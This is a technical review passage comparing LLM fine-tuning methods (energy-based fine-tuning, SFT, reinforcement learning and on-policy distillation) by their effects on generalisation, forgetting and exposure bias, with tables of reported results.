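On-policy distillation needs a teacher, and most reinforcement learning needs a reward. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, use neither. They compare the model's text with reference text through features, which are internal activations of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. If $\phi(x, y)$ is the list of features for a prompt and a response, the loss for a prompt is

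$$\left\| \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim p_\theta}[\phi(x, \hat{y})] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\phi(x, y)] \right\|^2$$

The loss is zero if the model's responses have the same average features as responses from the source $q$. It treats differently worded answers as similar if their features are similar, whereas the log-loss compares exact tokens.

For each prompt, the model writes $n$ continuations of only 8 tokens, and continuation $j$ earns the reward

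$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat{y}_j) \cdot \phi(y) - \frac{2}{n-1} \sum_{k \ne j} \phi(\hat{y}_j) \cdot \phi(\hat{y}_k)$$

The first term rewards similarity to the reference, and the rest penalises similarity to the model's other continuations. Suppose programs with a loop have the features (1, 0), programs with recursion have (0, 1), and references use each half the time. If three of four samples use a loop, those three each get an average reward of 1 − 1.33 = −0.33, while the recursive one gets 1. Training therefore makes recursion more likely until the two kinds are equally likely. One reference per prompt is enough, as long as similar prompts have references of different kinds.

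Qwen2.5-1.5B did better on programming problems after this training than after SFT, and at least as well as after reinforcement learning with unit tests. Its log-loss on held-out references was also lower than after SFT, whereas reinforcement learning raised it well above the original model's. Jelassi and colleagues write that the method achieves this without optimising the log-loss, but the objective they describe for practical use includes it. The new method also improved the model on programming languages other than Python, while SFT made it worse.

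They also found that an SFT model's feature-matching loss grows with the length of the text, which they interpreted as compounding error. Some growth would occur even without exposure bias, since small differences from the source add up over more tokens. The experiments can't show which part of the method helps, because the method changes the prefixes, the number of answers per prompt and the sign of some updates all at once.

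### Adapting to new rules

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in the same three ways, and the most influential comparison of the two changed all three at once. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions during training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the rule each time.

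| Task under the new rule | Start | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation figures are for single steps. The drop to 1.3% suggests that the model kept giving compass directions when the prompt asked for "left" or "right". The rule never varied in the SFT data, so the model could fit the data perfectly without using the rule in the prompt. This is a weakness of narrow SFT data, but it doesn't show that SFT on varied rules would fail too.

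The reinforcement learning runs also included a verifier. After each attempt, the model received its earlier answers with the verifier's comments and could try again. Chu and colleagues found that allowing more attempts improved generalisation, so these runs differed from SFT in more than the three features of interest. They also found that reinforcement learning needed an initial round of SFT to stabilise the output format.

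Later work disputes how much of the gap is due to the training method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) examines the training data as a possible cause and narrows the gap by filtering the SFT examples. It also cites evidence that SFT on a teacher's responses can match or beat reinforcement learning in relatively small models.

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the new data doesn't cover. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua et al., 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Eight models trained on mathematical reasoning improved from 11.3% to 56.0% on AIME 2024, but their instruction-following score fell from 71.3% to 52.7%. Three models trained to estimate the nutrients in meals learned to do so for almost any input. The share of non-food messages they recognised as such fell from 98.8%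 to 22.6%.

The average loss of general ability was 33.2 points. This is an unweighted average across 11 test scores, two of which came from the three nutrition models and fell by about 75 points each. Without those two, the average is 23.7 points. Tang and colleagues recovered most of the loss without further training by showing the fine-tuned model's response to the original model, which then wrote the final answer. They didn't test reinforcement learning, so their results show how severe forgetting can be after SFT but not whether another method would avoid it.

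*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison. The SFT data were correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter model. REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning, used rewards of 0 and 1 without a baseline. The table shows the change in accuracy on the training task, followed by the average accuracy loss on other tasks. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and training task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
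|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | +25.5, loss 36.4 | +7.5, loss −0.8 | +60.4, loss −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | +10.4, loss 29.2 | +11.9, loss −0.1 | +29.2, loss −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | +25.2, loss 27.8 | +17.8, loss 7.7 | +18.4, loss 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | +24.2, loss 5.6 | +5.7, loss 2.9 | +17.0, loss 0.2 |

REINFORCE forgot little, even though it gives wrong answers no weight when their reward is 0. Negative weights therefore aren't necessary to avoid forgetting, although GRPO, which has them, learned more in every row. For Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, REINFORCE and SFT brought similar gains but only SFT damaged other abilities, so less learning doesn't fully explain why REINFORCE forgot little.

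Chen and colleagues conclude that training on the model's own text reduces forgetting. In a further test, they used SFT to train models on their own correct responses. Forgetting was still severe when all the responses came from the original model, but mild or absent when the model wrote new ones at the start of each pass through the data. Thinking Machines Lab likewise found that SFT on Qwen3-32B's own samples made it worse at following instructions. The lab suspects that each batch shifts the model slightly by chance, so its older samples gradually stop matching what it would now write. However, writing new responses also gives the model a wider variety of answers per prompt, so Chen and colleagues' test doesn't isolate the effect of the prefixes.

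On-policy distillation can recover abilities that a model lost in earlier training. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation with the original model as the teacher then raised that score to 83%, and the score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

The reason for the difference in forgetting is disputed. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) link forgetting to how far training moves the model's distribution from where it started. Chen and colleagues found that this link didn't always hold in their experiments. Another possible cause is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Chen and colleagues reduced forgetting in SFT by lowering it, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through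 the data.

### Comparisons that change one thing

A fair test of exposure bias would change who writes the prefixes and keep everything else the same. Most comparisons change more than that:

| Comparison | Prefixes | Answers per prompt | Negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and reinforcement learning (Chu and colleagues; GRPO in Chen and colleagues) | changed | changed | changed |
| SFT and on-policy distillation (Thinking Machines Lab) | changed | changed | changed |
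| SFT and REINFORCE (Chen and colleagues) | changed | changed | same |
| Correct samples, with or without wrong ones (Zhu and colleagues) | same | same | changed |
| Soft targets, with or without hard ones (*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma*) | same | changed | same |
| Reference passages and the model's own choices (Hu and Ji) | changed | same | same |
| Teacher's text and student's text (Piskorz and colleagues) | changed | same | same |

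The experiment in the fifth row changes how many next tokens the target covers. Those in the last two rows come closest to the test needed for exposure bias.

*S2LMR* (Hu and Ji, 2026) studied a retriever, a model that searches a long document for the passages needed to answer a question. The retriever picks one passage at a time, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. Hu and Ji trained one version on the passages it had picked itself and a matched version on the correct passages. In a test with 400,000 candidate passages per question, the version trained on its own choices scored a wrong passage above the right one for 12 questions out of 100, compared with 4 for the version trained on correct passages.

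Training on the model's own prefixes thus worked worse than teacher forcing. After a wrong choice, the target no longer reliably showed what the model should do next, which was also a problem with scheduled sampling. The model even got worse at choosing the first passage, which doesn't depend on earlier ones, probably because all the steps share the same parameters. But the difference was only eight questions, and a retriever makes only a few choices, while a language model writes hundreds of tokens.

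Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, avoided unsuitable targets by using a teacher's full distribution at every prefix. They distilled Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-1B on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. Either the teacher or the student generated the text, and the researchers varied the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate separately.

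The best average accuracy was 73% with the teacher's text and 72% with the student's. With the forward KL divergence, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% with either text and at both learning rates. With the reverse divergence, it ranged from 35% to 72%. This may be because the forward push in the prime-number example is the difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1 in size, while the reverse push contains the logarithm of their ratio, which has no limit. A few tokens to which the teacher assigns almost no probability can therefore make reverse training unstable.

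Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. Scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one, and they differed only modestly between the two kinds of text. This result may be compatible with the contrary conclusion of Chen and colleagues, because a full distribution gives the student much more information than a single token does. Students trained on full distributions could learn the new task at a low learning rate, whereas models in ordinary SFT needed a higher one.

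Training on the student's own text did help on a harder version of the arithmetic task, with four numbers instead of three. For both directions of the divergence, success rates were 10 to 15% higher than with the teacher's text. The comparison changed only the prefixes, and it supports part of what Chu and colleagues claimed about generalisation. But the advantage didn't reliably last through reinforcement learning. Some students trained on the teacher's text began that stage with almost no correct answers and finished with the best results.

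When the teacher was told to reason in Spanish, students switched to Spanish almost completely under every combination except one. Students that wrote the text themselves and trained with the reverse divergence mostly stayed with English. The teacher presumably still gave English words a reasonable probability after an English prefix, so training did not push these students to switch.

The study's main weakness is its short responses, which averaged 94 to 135 tokens. In the measurements on GPT-2, exposure bias was probably small at such lengths and became substantial only over several hundred tokens. Piskorz and colleagues therefore added a test on mathematics problems, where responses averaged 622 tokens. In that test, combining the student's own text with the reverse divergence gave the highest accuracy at the lower learning rate. They ran each condition only once and treat the advantage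 as suggestive.
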